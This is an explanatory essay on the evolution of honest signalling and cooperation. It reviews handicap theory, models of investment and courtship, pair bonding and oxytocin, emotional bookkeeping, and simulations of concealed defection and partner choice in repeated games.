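The best-known theory of costly signals comes from the biologist Amotz Zahavi. In 1975 he proposed that ornaments such as the peacock's plumage are handicaps that demonstrate a male's quality because they make it harder for him to survive. He later extended this idea to all signals and wrote that "in order to be reliable, signals have to be costly". Many biologists rejected the handicap principle until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in which females could rely on males' signals. In the model, a given increase in the signal harms a low-quality male more than a high-quality one. Grafen concluded that Zahavi had been right, and most of the field agreed.

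Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that Grafen misinterpreted his own model. Each male in it invests as much in his signal as is worthwhile given his condition, rather than wasting resources to prove that he can, and selection favours signals that use fewer resources. Penn and Számadó think this supports a different idea that Zahavi published in 1977, that males adjust their signals to their condition. They propose "honorable retirement" for the handicap principle.

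Part of the disagreement arises because biologists have given "handicap" many meanings, but there is also a factual question of whether honest signallers must lose something by signalling. In the money-burning example they need not, because a signal that cost cooperators nothing and defectors 5 would still separate them, and nobody would pay the 5. The contractual penalty for defection works the same way, since it deters both players and neither pays it. Conversely, a signal that costs everybody 1 is uninformative, because both types will send it.

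Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, prove a general version of this point. Suppose a signaller, such as a hungry chick, asks for an amount z of some resource, and the receiver's best choice is to give ẑ. The signaller's benefit is B(z), which may keep rising beyond ẑ, so it is tempted to exaggerate. Its fitness also depends on the other consequences of signalling, T(z). If B and T add up, one form of T that keeps the signaller honest is

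T(z) = D − B′(ẑ)(z − ẑ) − (½B″(ẑ) + ε)(z − ẑ)²,

where ε is a positive number. The second term cancels the extra benefit from exaggerating slightly. Close to ẑ, the signaller's total fitness is then approximately

B(ẑ) + D − ε(z − ẑ)²,

which is highest when it asks for exactly ẑ. D is the part of T that remains when the signaller is honest, and its value makes no difference to where the maximum lies. An honest signal can therefore be costly, free or even beneficial to send regardless of the response. What matters is how the signaller's fitness changes if it exaggerates.

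This makes the theory harder to test, because measuring the costs to honest animals is not enough. *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health* reports that more intense begging did young birds no harm, but notes that a cost may appear only at dishonest levels of begging. Researchers can't easily observe those levels, because well-fed chicks don't beg voluntarily. The two critical papers share authors, but *Effectiveness of multi-component, dynamic begging displays as honest signals of nestling hunger* also describes a shift in recent theory away from the costs that signallers actually incur.

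Experiments with people also suggest that a high cost is not enough to keep a signal honest. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* compared costs that only high-quality senders bore with costs that differed between types, and concluded that trade-offs that depend on the sender's condition keep signals honest. LEVYNA, a Czech research group, ran three experiments on signals of commitment with more than 2,200 participants. Under time pressure, high-cost signals separated cooperative people from selfish ones more clearly, but didn't consistently predict who would cooperate later. When participants had more time, cooperators tended to choose low-cost signals, which predicted later cooperation better.

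### Investing in cooperation

In *Cooperation investments*, Lie-Panis and Hilbe model a signal that works because cooperators gain more from being trusted. The signal is an effort that makes someone a better partner, such as learning a community's language or training for a job. This effort makes later cooperation easier, even if it benefits nobody at the time. Courtship may work in a similar way.

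The model is a repeated trust game. A long-lived player, the actor, meets a series of choosers, who each play once. If a chooser trusts the actor, the chooser loses γ and the actor gains b. The actor can then reciprocate, losing c and giving the chooser β, or cheat, which changes neither payoff. If the chooser doesn't trust the actor, both get 0. Later choosers know whether the actor last reciprocated or cheated.

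Actors differ in patience. An actor's discount factor, δ, is how much a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth to them now. In the main example, half the actors are patient, with δ = 0.75, and half are impatient, with δ = 0.25. Choosers know these proportions but can't tell which type they are facing. Both b and β are 1, and reciprocating initially reduces the payoff by 0.9.

An actor who reciprocates gives up c now to secure the next chooser's trust, which is worth δb. Reciprocating is worthwhile only if c is no more than δb, which is 0.75 for a patient actor and 0.25 for an impatient one. When c is 0.9, both prefer to cheat, so nobody trusts them. But before meeting any choosers, an actor can make an investment of k that permanently lowers c to 0.5. A patient actor who has invested will reciprocate, but an impatient one will still cheat.

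Suppose first that choosers can't see the investment. Half of newcomers will cheat, so trusting them blindly is worthwhile only if γ is at most 0.5. In that case, a patient actor who invests earns 0.5 in every round, which is worth 0.5 × 0.75/(1 − 0.75) = 1.5 at the time of investing. Without investing, the actor could cheat the first chooser, which is worth 0.75. The difference is 0.75, so a patient actor will invest only if k is at most 0.75.

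If choosers can see the investment, they can refuse to trust anybody who hasn't made it. The alternative to investing is now worth 0, so a patient actor will pay up to 1.5. An impatient actor who invests can cheat one chooser before losing everybody's trust, and this is worth only 0.25. The general conditions for the honest equilibrium, with subscripts for the patient (F) and impatient (P) types and for the lowered cost (L), are

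δ<sub>P</sub>b < k ≤ δ<sub>F</sub>(b − c<sub>L</sub>)/(1 − δ<sub>F</sub>) and γ ≤ β.

With these numbers, k must be above 0.25 and no more than 1.5. Every investor then reciprocates, so a chooser can trust any investor even if γ is as high as 1. When k is 0.25 or less, both types can invest, and choosers learn nothing from the investment. In this pooling equilibrium, choosers will again trust only if γ is at most 0.5, the chance of meeting a patient actor.

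| Cost of investing (k) | Patient actor's gain from investing, then reciprocating | Impatient actor's gain from investing, then cheating | Who invests | Highest γ at which choosers trust investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.05 | Both types | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.25 | Patient actors only | 1 |
| 1.6 | −0.1 | −1.35 | Nobody | – |

Making the investment smaller can therefore destroy cooperation. Suppose a chooser gives up 0.6 to trust somebody. With an investment of 0.3, only patient actors invest, and choosers trust them. With an investment of 0.2, impatient actors have a reason to invest too. Choosers would then be giving up 0.6 for an even chance of receiving 1, so they stop trusting investors, and nobody has a reason to invest.

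Investing separates trustworthy actors from cheats less cleanly when patience varies continuously, as Lie-Panis and Hilbe show in their supplement, *Investing in cooperation*. With b = 1, an actor reciprocates after investing only if δ is at least 0.5. But if the investment costs 0.3, everybody with δ of at least 0.3 will invest, and those between 0.3 and 0.5 will then cheat. If patience were spread evenly from 0 to 1, 70 per cent of actors would invest and 50 per cent would reciprocate, so five investors in seven would be trustworthy. The signal becomes perfectly reliable only when the investment costs at least as much as reciprocating once, which here is 0.5.

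These conditions show when cooperation can last, but not whether a population will reach it. A population where nobody trusts and nobody reciprocates is also in equilibrium, whatever the costs. Lie-Panis and Hilbe therefore simulated 50 actors and 50 choosers who copied successful strategies and occasionally tried random ones. For simplicity, each actor played repeatedly with the same chooser. Cooperation appeared over a much wider range of costs when the investment was visible than when it was hidden, but cooperation rates were only moderate. They fell as the costs of investing and trusting rose, and cooperation disappeared before those costs reached their theoretical limits.

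Lie-Panis and Hilbe looked closely at two cases, both within the theoretical range for honest signalling. With k = 0.375 and γ = 0.25, cooperation did well, though less well than when the investment was hidden. With k = 1.375 and γ = 0.75, cooperation was rare. One likely reason is that a large investment leaves little room for error. According to the payoff formula in the supplement, a patient actor who invests 1.375 loses overall if more than about one chooser in twelve distrusts investors, while one who invests 0.375 gains even if only a quarter of choosers trust investors. Choosers also had more to learn when the investment was visible, with 64 possible strategies instead of 8.

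The model also assumes that choosers see the investment itself, so an actor can't fake it. If an impatient actor could forge a diploma for less than 0.25, the forgery would be worthwhile however expensive the real training was.

A laboratory experiment supports the idea that people read investments as signals. In Casoria and Ciccone's *Do upfront investments increase cooperation?*, participants paid in advance to raise the payoff from cooperating, and either they or the experimenters set the amount. Cooperation was rare without investments and more common with them in both cases. But when the investment was low, people cooperated less if their partners had chosen the amount than if the experimenters had imposed it, apparently because they took a low investment as a sign that their partner was unwilling to cooperate. When the investment was high, cooperation was about the same whether the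 amount was chosen or imposed.

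## Bonds, courtship and cheating in animals

Many animals cooperate for years with one unrelated partner, without contracts or courts. *What makes a pair bond in a Neotropical primate* distinguishes pair living, in which a male and a female share a territory, from pair bonding, in which they also have a friendly relationship that outlasts one breeding season. Maned wolves live in pairs but spend much of their time apart. According to *Effects of oxytocin receptor agonism on acquisition and expression of pair bonding*, bonded animals seek out their partner, attack strangers, become distressed when separated and mate mainly with each other. *What's in a Moment* estimates that about 90 per cent of bird species are monogamous in this loose sense, compared with 15 per cent of primates and 4 to 5 per cent of mammals.

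### Why bonded partners still face a dilemma

In barnacle geese, the male stands guard while the female feeds, and he defends the eggs when she takes a break from incubating them. Either bird could instead put that effort into its own survival or other matings. Sadedin and colleagues cite a study of starlings in which males with smaller clutches incubated less and put more effort into attracting other females. Their mates didn't make up the difference, and fewer eggs hatched.

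Parental care is sometimes a snowdrift game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. If one parent can raise some of the young alone, caring alone is better than letting them all die. In the payoffs used so far, this could raise S from −1 to 1, which is more than the 0 for mutual defection. Each parent then gains by deserting first, because the other does better to stay. Grooming is closer to the prisoner's dilemma, since an animal that grooms a partner and gets nothing back has only lost time.

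Parents can also adjust to each other's effort while raising their young. One model that Sadedin and colleagues discuss predicts that a parent will make up for only part of a drop in its partner's effort, but in experiments parents have done anything from ignoring the change to compensating fully or copying it. In another model, parents take turns, for example by waiting to fetch more food until the other has made a trip. Taking turns resembles Schelling's advice to divide a bargain into small steps, because neither parent risks much at a time.

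### The hormonal feedback loop

Sadedin and colleagues describe a feedback loop that could sustain cooperation without any calculation. When one mammal grooms another, the grooming releases endorphins, the body's own opioids, and oxytocin, a hormone that also acts in birth and nursing. Oxytocin strengthens the animal's memory of its partner, which makes it more likely to groom the same partner again and trigger another release. The response depends on the social context, so attachment can adjust to how the partner behaves. Birds have a similar hormone, mesotocin, which may play the same role.

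Some of the best evidence on oxytocin and bonding in wild animals comes from *Urinary oxytocin and social bonding in related and unrelated wild chimpanzees* (Crockford, Wittig and colleagues, 2013), which measured the hormone in urine collected after single bouts of grooming. Oxytocin was higher when a chimpanzee had groomed with a bond partner than when it had groomed with another chimpanzee or not at all. Kinship, sexual interest and grooming length did not explain the difference. *Endogenous peripheral oxytocin measures can give insight into the dynamics* adds that oxytocin was no higher after grooming with a non-bonded partner than after resting. The hormone therefore seems to respond to the relationship and not just to touch. But the chimpanzees already had their bonds, so these measurements can't show that oxytocin created them.

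Cheng, Samuni and colleagues (2025) found no significant effect of grooming on urinary oxytocin in 601 samples from 33 bonobos (*Oxytocin activity is not linked to out-group prosociality in wild bonobos*). This doesn't directly contradict the chimpanzee result, because they included grooming only as a control variable and did not separate grooming with bonded partners from grooming with others.

In prairie voles, small rodents that form pair bonds, oxytocin in the brain helps animals develop a preference for their mate, and drugs that block its receptor disrupt that preference. Long, Hoglen and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding*, studied voles that lacked a working receptor because of a genetic change. Each vole lived with a mate and then chose between the mate and a stranger. After six hours together, females without the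 receptor preferred their mate as clearly as normal females did. After five days together, all ten normal males preferred their mate, but of the nine males without the receptor, five preferred their mate, three preferred the stranger and one had no strong preference.

Oxytocin therefore helps voles to bond, but they can bond without it. Voles that lack the oxytocin receptor from the start of life may develop other ways of bonding, which could explain why blocking the receptor in adults has a larger effect. The hormone may also work partly through the partner's behaviour. Cavanaugh, Huffman and colleagues gave an oxytocin-like drug to one member of established pairs of marmosets, which are small monkeys (*Marmosets treated with oxytocin are more socially attractive to their long-term mate*, 2015). The treated animals were no more affectionate than before, but their untreated mates found them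 more attractive.

Some evidence supports each link in the loop, but it comes from different species and much of it is correlational. Sadedin and colleagues acknowledge that little research has examined the brain chemistry of coordination between partners in species other than humans.

### What duets and dances are for

Many bonded birds and some primates perform elaborate displays together. Sadedin and colleagues suggest that these displays contribute to the same loop. A duet works only if both partners pay attention and adjust to each other, so it is a series of small social dilemmas in which a failure does little harm. Siamangs, a kind of gibbon, duet most at the start of a relationship and improve with practice. Neotropical wrens learn rules specific to a new partner within the first few days.

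A rival explanation is territorial defence, since a well-coordinated duet could show outsiders that two animals will fight together. The evidence suggests that this is at most part of the answer. Among Neotropical wren species, coordination was greatest where breeding seasons were long, but it was unrelated to competition within the species. In horneros, South American birds that duet, duetting was associated with the quality of the territory, but the survival of the young was associated with the duets and not with the territory's features. This is a correlation, and birds that duet well may simply be better parents.

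Another possible explanation for duets is mate guarding, in which a bird joins its partner's song to keep rivals away. Sadedin and colleagues count the low rate of extra-pair paternity in duetting species against this, although successful guarding would also produce a low rate. Java sparrows provide better evidence against mate guarding. They performed their duet dances even when no other bird was present, and dancing together strongly predicted mating.

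Displays may also manipulate the partner. In a model by Maria Servedio and colleagues, costly displays evolve because they exploit an existing bias that makes the partner invest more in the young. This works only if extra effort by both parents together benefits the young more than the sum of what each parent's extra effort would achieve alone. A display could then increase cooperation without being an honest signal of anything. But Sadedin and colleagues point out that manipulation alone doesn't explain why partners coordinate their displays so closely.

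Some biologists think that duets signal commitment. If a duet took months to learn, a bird that left its partner would lose all that work. The wrens learn theirs in a few days, so this explanation is unlikely to apply to them, but a partner that never learns to coordinate may still be revealing that it is inattentive.

### Emotional bookkeeping

An animal that cooperates with several others needs some record of how each has treated it. Filippo Aureli, Gabriele Schino and others suggested that animals keep this record through emotional bookkeeping, in which each interaction changes a lasting feeling toward that partner and the feeling guides the next decision. This mechanism is simpler than the mental score of favours given and received that primatologists once proposed for monkeys and apes. The animal has to recognise individuals, but it doesn't have to remember who did what and when.

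Several observations fit this hypothesis. Female macaques return grooming over long periods, not just immediately. In male macaques, friendly contact predicted which animals would form coalitions in the mating season several weeks later, even after researchers controlled for contact during the season itself. But these patterns might also arise just because animals stay near the same companions, and nobody can observe the feelings directly.

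Evers (2016), in *Intermediate-term emotional bookkeeping is necessary for long-term reciprocal grooming partner preferences*, therefore used a simulation, the EMO-model, to ask how long such feelings must last. Twenty virtual macaques move around, groom, threaten and fight. Each has a "liking" for every other, between 0 and 1, which rises when that animal grooms it and otherwise fades. After t days without grooming, a liking that started at L is about

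L × 0.5<sup>t/h</sup>,

where h is the half-life in days. If the half-life is one day, an eighth of the liking remains after three days. If it is a month, more than 90 per cent remains. Evers tried five rates of fading, from almost immediate to a half-life of a month, and five degrees of choosiness about grooming partners. Each combination ran ten times for two simulated years.

When feelings faded almost at once, the simulated animals had no lasting favourites. When feelings lasted a month, a little grooming was enough to keep a liking high, so the animals liked nearly everybody and had no clear favourites. Stable preferences formed only when feelings had a half-life of about a day and the animals were very choosy. An animal then groomed those it liked, which made them like it more. Even so, an animal kept the same preferred partner for only 2.25 months on average, compared with 1.25 to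 1.7 months in most other settings. Preferences rarely lasted a year or more, whereas real primates can keep bonds for several years.

The figure of one day depends on how the model builds up liking. In *Emotional bookkeeping and differentiated affiliative relationships*, Zijlstra, de Vries and Sterck made new relationships slow to develop and strong ones slow to fade, which they considered closer to what researchers see in real primates. They also varied how much grooming it took to raise liking from its minimum to its maximum. Bonds were most stable when liking grew slowly and faded moderately slowly. With an hour of grooming and a half-life of four days, the pattern of likings at one time explained 89 per cent of the variation half a year later, compared with 39 per cent under the original rules. With ten minutes of grooming, the new rules gave 8 per cent.

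Slow bonding might also protect an animal from a partner that is friendly only briefly, but the EMO-model can't test this because it contains no cheats. In the model, liking depends only on grooming, so an animal doesn't like a grooming partner any less after that partner attacks it.

### Commitment against strict reciprocity

Back and Flache (2006) included defectors in their simulation for *The Viability of Cooperation Based on Interpersonal Commitment*. They had noticed that friends often help each other without keeping track of favours, and asked whether such behaviour could survive in competition. In each round, some of the 25 agents randomly fall into distress. They ask others for help and lose fitness if they don't get it. Helping also reduces the helper's fitness, and an agent can help only one other per round, and only if it isn't in distress itself. Agents whose fitness falls too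 low die, and more successful strategies are more likely to replace them.

A strict reciprocator tracks the balance of help and refusals with each partner, and a tolerant one allows a larger imbalance. A weakly committed agent favours those who have helped it. A strongly committed agent also favours those it has helped, so it becomes attached faster. Each strategy started with 20 agents against 5 defectors, who took help but never gave it.

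| Strategy | Share of runs in which it eliminated the defectors |
|---|---|
| Strict reciprocity | 2.5% |
| Weak commitment | 5.1% |
| Unconditional cooperation | about 11% |
| Tolerant reciprocity | 13.2% |
| Strong commitment | 67.7% |

Strict reciprocators failed largely because luck is uneven. If Ben needs help a second time before he can repay Ann, she refuses him, even though he would have repaid her later. Strongly committed agents ignore such imbalances. They also tend to settle into pairs, so several of them seldom ask the same agent for help at once. Attachment between two such agents grows at least twice as fast as attachment to a defector, because each helps the other. A defector therefore gets help only when no closer friend is asking.

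Weak commitment did worse than tolerant reciprocity, and strong commitment did less well in mixed populations. When Back and Flache started with 40 per cent strongly committed agents, 40 per cent tolerant reciprocators and 20 per cent defectors, the defectors won 51 per cent of runs and the committed agents 46.3 per cent. Some committed agents had become attached to reciprocators and kept asking them for help despite repeated refusals.

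The defectors in these simulations were also crude. A cleverer cheat could help a few times, wait until its partner was attached, and then stop. Back and Flache acknowledge that such cheating might undermine commitment, because a committed agent cannot retaliate against a partner who exploits it.

### Cheating between partners

Real animals cheat their partners, most obviously by mating outside the pair. Most pair-bonding species are not genetically monogamous, so a male may help raise chicks that another male fathered. Such mating is easier to hide than a failure to incubate, but males may still detect it to some extent. One study that Sadedin and colleagues cite found that male reed buntings invested less in broods with more extra-pair young.

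Cheating can also begin before the bond does. Biologists have often treated courtship as a signal of how much care a male will provide, but he provides that care only after the female has chosen him, and he can still change how much he gives. The pied flycatcher is one of the few possible cases of deceit between mates that Sadedin and colleagues cite. A male who already has a mate may sing at a second nest site some distance away and attract another female. He then usually gives most of his help to the first nest, leaving the second female to raise her young largely alone. Rauno Alatalo and colleagues argued in 1981 that the distance between the sites hides the first mate from the second. But the second female might realize from his frequent absences that he already has a mate, and accept him anyway because a longer search would delay breeding.

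Nursery-web spiders are a clearer example, although they don't form pair bonds. A male courts a female with prey wrapped in silk, and she eats it while they mate. Some males instead wrap something inedible, such as a piece of plant or the remains of an insect they have already eaten. The silk hides the contents, so the female may accept the gift and begin mating before she can check it. She tends to end the mating sooner if the gift is worthless, but the male still gains some time to mate.

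Reports of deceit within established bonds are rare in animals other than humans. Sadedin and colleagues offer two explanations. Deceit may be generally infeasible between partners who spend so much time together, since an animal can hardly pretend to groom its mate or sit on the eggs. Alternatively, deceit may be feasible in some activities, but cooperation in those activities has died out, so researchers now see only the kinds of cooperation that cheats could not fake.

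Sexual fidelity fits the second explanation, since it is easy to fake and often missing from pairs that otherwise cooperate well. But this is weak evidence, because extra-pair mating can bring benefits large enough to tempt animals even if they couldn't hide it. A better test would compare many shared tasks that differ in how easily a partner can check them. If the second explanation is right, cooperation should be least common in the tasks that are hardest to check, even when the gains from cheating are similar. Researchers may also miss some deceit, since an animal that fools its partner may fool a human observer too.

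## The pair-bond simulation: attachment, courtship and deceit

Researchers can't easily control how well real animals deceive each other, but in a simulation they can give deceit no penalty, give it a large one or make it impossible, and compare the results. Sadedin and colleagues did this with their population of 500 agents, and also tested whether emotional bookkeeping and courtship could protect cooperation from noise and deceit.

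### The life of an agent

Each agent has four emotional states, which are numbers between −1 and 1. Each state controls one choice.

| Emotional state | Choice it controls |
|---|---|
| Attachment | Stay with the partner or leave |
| Cooperativeness | Cooperate or defect |
| Deceit | After defecting, conceal the defection or not |
| Courtship | Court the partner or form a bond |

Six inherited numbers govern each state, for a total of 24. One is the base level, where the state starts with every new partner, and another is the rate at which the state decays back toward that level. The other four are the agent's responses to mutual cooperation (R), exploiting a cooperator (T), being exploited (S) and mutual defection (P). All of these numbers start random, so strategies such as Tit-for-Tat have to evolve rather than being written in.

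In each of the 100,000 iterations, the program pairs all unattached agents at random, and each agent chooses whether to court or to bond. A bond requires both to agree, so they court if either prefers to. In a courtship interaction they cooperate or defect as they would in the real game, and their emotions change accordingly, but instead of the game's payoffs they receive only a fixed deduction, which was zero in the main experiments. Either can then leave without penalty, or they can continue for up to 20 interactions. Most courtships were far shorter, and even the top quartile averaged only about three interactions.

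Once both agree to bond, they play a real round of the prisoner's dilemma in that iteration and in each later one, until one of them dies or leaves. Agents still unattached at the end of an iteration earn nothing from it. If either partner ends a bond, both incur a divorce cost. About one agent in a hundred dies in each iteration, so a bond that neither partner ends lasts about 50 rounds on average.

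An agent that defects can conceal the defection at an additional cost. A cooperating partner still loses 1, but its emotions change as they would after mutual cooperation. If the partner also defected, its emotions change as they would if it had exploited a cooperator. Concealment in the model is complete because agents respond to the outcome they perceive, not the payoff they receive.

### From feelings to decisions

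After each interaction, a state s changes in two steps. First the agent adds twice its inherited response G to the outcome it perceived:

ŝ = s + 2G.

The result then moves part of the way back toward the base level b, at the decay rate v:

new s = ŝ + v(b − ŝ).

The state determines the probability of staying, cooperating, concealing or courting:

- 0 if s is below −0.5
- s + 0.5 if s is at least −0.5 and below 0.5
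- 1 if s is 0.5 or more.

Suppose Ann's attachment has a base level of 0.2 and a decay rate of 0.1, and that her response to mutual cooperation is 0.1 and to being exploited is −0.3. She meets Ben with an attachment of 0.2, which gives her a 70 per cent chance of staying. Mutual cooperation raises her attachment to 0.4, and decay lowers it to 0.38. A second round raises it to 0.58, which decays to 0.542, and she is now certain to stay.

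If Ben then defects openly, her attachment falls to 0.542 − 0.6 = −0.058, and decay toward the base level raises it to about −0.03, which gives her a 47 per cent chance of staying. If Ben conceals the defection, she perceives another round of mutual cooperation, and her attachment rises to about 0.69. She is then certain to stay, although she has just lost 1.

The same defection has different effects at different stages of a relationship.

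| Rounds of mutual cooperation so far | Ann's attachment | Chance she stays after an open defection | Chance she stays after a concealed defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 16% | 88% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 47% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.82 | 72% | 100% |

Ann treats established partners more leniently, even though she remembers no particular event. To test how much this matters, Sadedin and colleagues ran the simulation with emotional bookkeeping switched off, so that each state took the value of the agent's response to the latest outcome. With the same inherited numbers, Ann would then have a 60 per cent chance of staying after mutual cooperation and a 20 per cent chance after an open defection, however long she and Ben had been together.

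### Cooperation despite mistakes

Sadedin and colleagues varied the error rate from 0 to 20 per cent and tried every combination of their main settings, with 112 replicates. In most of the results they report in detail, agents sometimes misperceived what their partner did. When agents instead sometimes did the opposite of what they intended, cooperation was lower overall, but the patterns were similar.

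The baseline had a divorce cost of 4, free courtship and no deceit. Emotional bookkeeping and courtship each helped cooperation survive more noise. Bookkeeping generally had the larger effect, and the two together did better than either alone. The combination still helped when the researchers changed the mutation and mortality rates and the starting traits, and when they enlarged the population.

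The simulation was also run with two other games. In the stag hunt, where cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator, cooperation was generally higher, and courtship without bookkeeping made little difference to it or reduced it. In the snowdrift game, where one parent can raise some young alone, combining bookkeeping with courtship increased the agents' total payoff, so the benefit of the combination isn't limited to the prisoner's dilemma.

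The combination works because an agent can use courtship to judge how often a partner defects. Suppose Ann always cooperates, Ben cooperates with probability x, and Ann misperceives his action with probability ξ. She then perceives cooperation with probability

q = (1 − ξ)x + ξ(1 − x).

If decay is negligible, her attachment changes on average by

2[qG<sub>R</sub> + (1 − q)G<sub>S</sub>]

in each interaction, where G<sub>R</sub> is her response to mutual cooperation and G<sub>S</sub> her response to being exploited. With responses of 0.1 and −0.3, the average change is positive only if q is above 0.75. If one perception in ten is wrong, this means that Ben must cooperate more than about 81 per cent of the time. Evolution can move this threshold by changing the two responses.

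| Ben's behaviour | How often he appears to cooperate | Average change in Ann's attachment per interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 90% | +0.12 |
| Defects openly 30% of the time | 66% | −0.07 |
| Defects 30% of the time and always conceals it | 90% | +0.12 |

Ann cannot tell from a single interaction which kind of partner she has, because even an honest one sometimes appears to defect. Over several interactions, however, her attachment tends to rise with an honest partner and fall with an open cheat. Courtship lets her gather this evidence before a defection or a divorce can lower her payoff.

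Sadedin and colleagues say that this way of detecting cheats is impossible without emotional bookkeeping. Agents with a one-round memory can still leave a partner who seems to defect, but they lose many honest partners too. If such an agent left after 80 per cent of apparent defections and stayed otherwise, it would leave the open cheat after about four interactions and the honest partner after about twelve. In the baseline, it would lose 4 each time it mistakenly left a bonded partner.

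Concealment defeats this method. In the last row of the table, Ben looks exactly like an honest partner, assuming that Ann misperceives his apparent actions at the same rate as an honest partner's. A longer courtship doesn't help, because it only gives her more of the same false evidence. Her average payoff from a bond with him is 1.8 a round, compared with 3 from an honest partner, but her emotional states don't respond to that difference.

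### The strategies that evolved

At the end of 12 replicates of several scenarios, Sadedin and colleagues classified the agents by how they would respond to each outcome. Without bookkeeping, many agents in noisy conditions were defectors or "triggers", which cooperated only after mutual cooperation. When noise was low, agents resembling Win-Stay/Lose-Shift were also common. This strategy repeats its last move after a good outcome and changes it after a bad one.

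With bookkeeping, the same agent could behave differently depending on its current feelings. When its attachment and cooperativeness were high, it often cooperated regardless of what had happened, or after anything except being exploited. When they were neutral, unconditional cooperation was rare, and triggers and defectors were more common. When they were negative, a significant minority of agents would leave even after mutual cooperation, so the relationship was probably beyond repair.

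Unconditional cooperation is normally easy to exploit and was rare without bookkeeping. Emotional agents mostly reserved it for partners who had apparently earned it. Courtship increased the share of cooperators and reduced the share of defectors.

Neither mechanism eliminated opportunists, which defected after mutual cooperation but cooperated after T, P or both. Given the calculation above, bookkeeping and courtship should make such partners easier to detect. Sadedin and colleagues suggest that opportunism remained worthwhile because there were now more cooperators to exploit, even if each was harder to exploit.

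### How the cost of leaving affects cooperation

In most conditions, agents cooperated most when they could divorce but faced a penalty for it. The main exception was at low noise with no courtship, deceit or emotional bookkeeping, where forbidding divorce produced the most cooperation.

A divorce cost deters agents from exploiting one partner after another. An agent that defects on a trusting partner and finds another in the next iteration can earn 5 each time if divorce is free, but only 1 if each divorce costs 4. An agent that stays and cooperates earns 3, so any cost above 2 removes the advantage of defecting. Sadedin and colleagues found that cooperators usually left defectors but stayed with one another, so defectors incurred the cost much more often. They describe divorce as a collective punishment for defection.

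However, divorce also penalizes the victim. A cooperator who meets a defector and leaves after one round loses 1 in the game and 4 in the divorce. If its next partner cooperates, it can recover a divorce cost of 4 in two rounds and the highest cost tested, 16, in six. If most of the unattached agents are defectors, leaving may never be worthwhile.

This also helps explain why courtship had a large effect when divorce was costly but only a slight one when it was free. An agent that discovers a defector during courtship avoids a total loss of 5 in the baseline, but only 1 when divorce is free. Courtship also had little effect when divorce was forbidden, perhaps because a partner that had behaved well during courtship could then defect without risking separation. The effect of emotional bookkeeping depended much less on the cost of divorce.

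### Courtship as wasted time

Courtship can deter exploitation even if the partners learn nothing about each other. *Building trust by wasting time* (Bergstrom, Kerr and Lachmann, 2006) models a game in which a recipient either accepts or declines a partnership with an actor. If she accepts, the actor can cooperate, which gives each of them 2, or exploit her, which gives him 3 and her −1. If she notices that he has exploited her, she leaves, and both look for new partners. Players don't know how others behaved in earlier partnerships.

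An actor who always cooperates earns 2 in every round. One who always exploits earns 3, but has to find a new partner each time. If a round takes time t<sub>2</sub> and finding a new partner takes t<sub>1</sub>, their earnings per unit of time are

2/t<sub>2</sub> for cooperating and 3/(t<sub>1</sub> + t<sub>2</sub>) for exploiting.

Cooperation is more profitable than exploitation only if t<sub>1</sub> is more than half of t<sub>2</sub>. Suppose a round takes ten days and finding a new partner takes two. Cooperating earns 0.2 a day and exploiting earns 0.25, so actors will exploit and recipients will refuse to deal with them. If recipients insist on four days of courtship first, exploiting earns only 3/16, or about 0.19 a day, which makes cooperation the better choice even though nobody enjoys the courtship or learns anything from it. Any courtship longer than three days would be enough.

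Bergstrom and colleagues call courtship a sort of advance punishment, because cooperators go through it once while exploiters must repeat it with every victim. Spending money at the start of a partnership can have the same effect, as gift exchange does in earlier economic models they cite. Spending time has the advantage that the recipient can't keep it and leave.

They also argue that each recipient has a selfish reason to insist on courtship, since an actor would otherwise have an immediate incentive to exploit her. But once courtship is over, the actor holds back because he would have to spend time courting somebody else. A single recipient could therefore skip courtship and still be safe, as long as everybody else required it. She would have a reason of her own to insist on it if exploiters could seek out recipients who didn't. Otherwise the custom might be hard to sustain, because each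 pair would rather leave the wasteful courtship to others.

This mechanism can't explain the main results of the pair-bond simulation, where courtship took no time and didn't reduce payoffs if the pair bonded within the same iteration. Courtship works as a test there. The divorce cost is closer to Bergstrom and colleagues' wasted time, since both penalise an agent that keeps changing partners. Neither penalty helps if the victim doesn't notice the exploitation, because the cheat then never has to find a new partner. In Bergstrom and colleagues' game, a concealed exploiter would complete one courtship and then earn 3 in every round.

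### Starting again with a new partner

Partners can also build a penalty for leaving into the game. *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts* (Berker and Conitzer, 2024) studies anonymous players who can leave a partner at any time and start again with someone else. If everybody cooperated from the first round, a "serial defector" could exploit one partner after another. A "hazing period", during which new partners earn less than they will later, deters this because a player who cheats has to go through it again.

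For sufficiently patient players, such a plan is stable if, at every stage, the total payoff given up so far is greater than what a player could gain by deviating. With the payoffs used in the pair-bond simulation, one round of mutual defection at the start is enough, because it lowers each partner's payoff by 3, while defecting on a cooperator later gains only 2. A player who completes the first round, defects in the second and then leaves earns 0 and then 5, an average of 2.5 a round, while loyal partners eventually earn 3 a round.

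An evolving population may not reach the shortest sufficient hazing period. In *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) simulated populations in which more successful plans spread. In their main example, mutual defection has a payoff of 1 instead of 0, so one round of hazing exactly cancels the gain from cheating and two rounds are needed to outweigh it. The populations tended to settle on plans with more hazing than necessary, because more starting conditions led to these plans. *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* extends the theory to partners in different roles, who may need different amounts of hazing.

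Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025), in *Repeated games with partner choice*, compared simulated populations with and without the option to leave a partner. The option to leave raised average cooperation by 42 per cent over the range of payoffs and relationship lengths tested, and didn't reduce it for any combination. This happened even though free exit rules out an equilibrium in which everybody cooperates from the first round, since mutants could defect and then leave.

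Cooperators stay together and leave defectors, so defectors looking for a new partner mostly find one another. Being able to leave also makes it easier for a population to escape from universal defection. In such a population, agents that defect once and leave do as well as agents that defect and stay, so they can become common by chance. Once they are common, a mutant that defects once, stays, and then cooperates with any partner who has also stayed can do better than the rest, because staying works much like a secret handshake.

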